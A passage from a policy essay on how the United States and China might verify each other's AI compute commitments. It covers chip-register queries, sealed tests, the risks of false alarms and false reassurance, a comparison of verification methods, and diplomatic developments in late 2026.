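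The verifier could also abuse the method by claiming that the prover had failed a test that never took place, or by passing off its own embarrassing mistake as a test. To prevent this, the verifier should give the router a commitment to each planted number and the correct answer before it sends the query.

The same idea could work for models and training runs. The two states could run a sealed test on a model they both know is over the limit and check that the model fails. They could also run a training job of known size and check that the logs give the right total.

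A bolder test would check whether a government can detect smuggling. In 2007, US government investigators used a fake company to get a licence to buy radioactive material, which exposed a weakness in the licensing system. A neutral body could similarly smuggle a few marked chips into a country and see whether they appeared on the register. The country would have to agree to the test beforehand, or it would reasonably treat the operation as espionage.

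### Are queries worth the trouble?

Queries depend heavily on intelligence. A register tells the verifier only what the prover chose to declare, while spies might learn about a secret data centre. Sceptics could therefore argue that intelligence agencies already find out more than any query would reveal. Harack and colleagues agree that satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a state's computing infrastructure, but consider them of limited use for finding out what the computers are doing. Intelligence is also hard to show to anyone else. A verifier with a number from a secret source can use a query to put a discrepancy on record with both governments, without explaining where it got the number.

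False alarms are another concern, particularly between nuclear powers. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A missing chip is much less urgent, and the two sides could take days or weeks to investigate it. But during a crisis over Taiwan, officials could mistake a no-hit for preparation for war when they would normally put it down to a typing error. Private investigation and an agreed threshold would reduce this risk, but a leak to the press could undo both.

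False reassurance seems to be the most serious problem. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order, while Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons in buildings there that they didn't visit. The discovery led the agency to seek wider access, under an extra agreement that states may choose to sign. A run of perfect answers from a chip register could mislead governments in the same way. With every result, officials could publish an estimate of the computing power that the queries didn't cover, though a president defending an agreement would probably quote only the result.

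The alternatives share some of these weaknesses:

| Method | What the verifier learns | What it can miss | The prover's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | One answer at a time | Anything outside the records | The follow-up may expose a site |
| Full declarations | The whole list at once | Anything left off the list | The list could help an enemy choose targets |
| Inspections | Whatever inspectors see on the day | Sites they don't visit, equipment that has moved | People may notice unrelated secrets |
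| Continuous monitoring | What happens at declared sites all year | Undeclared sites | Foreign equipment inside the data centre |

A full declaration is simpler than a query system and reveals more, so queries are worth building only when the lists are too sensitive to hand over. Queries also cost much less than sending people to every site. Continuous monitoring is the only method in the table that can follow a training run as it happens, but it is the hardest to build. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert opinion on what it would take to build monitoring hardware that rivals could both rely on ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

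Most specialists would combine the methods. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends using technical checks alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. In such a system, queries would mainly help decide where inspectors should go, and they could begin before the monitoring hardware was ready.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

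The United States and China were talking about AI in late 2026, but not about checking each other's claims. In September they proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations of AI theft and the mistrust described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue and set up the incident channel. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but do not mention verification.

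EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that by 12 November the two countries were still developing the channel and planned to compare their methods for testing advanced models. Shared testing methods would be useful later, because the two sides can't verify a model's score until they agree on how to measure it. The channel could also carry simple queries. After a cyberattack, for example, one government could send the fingerprint of the AI model responsible and ask whether it matched a model on the other's register.

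Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

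The promise the two presidents started with would also be among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort, but think the same effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how AI developers manage risks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement has no provision for one state to check another, but an independent laboratory that had tested a company's model could become a source of records that the company's government didn't control. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain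 will need both the United States and China on board.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closest to calling for verification. On 23 November, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A day later, he told the Security Council that countries needed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Such methods would verify how dangerous AI systems are, which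 is different from verifying that a state is keeping its promises.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On the day of that speech, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two powers could check each other's AI commitments. It discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims, and how to check them through oversight, technical proofs or shared infrastructure. The scholars expect practical arrangements to need more research and testing, with both governments and industry involved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
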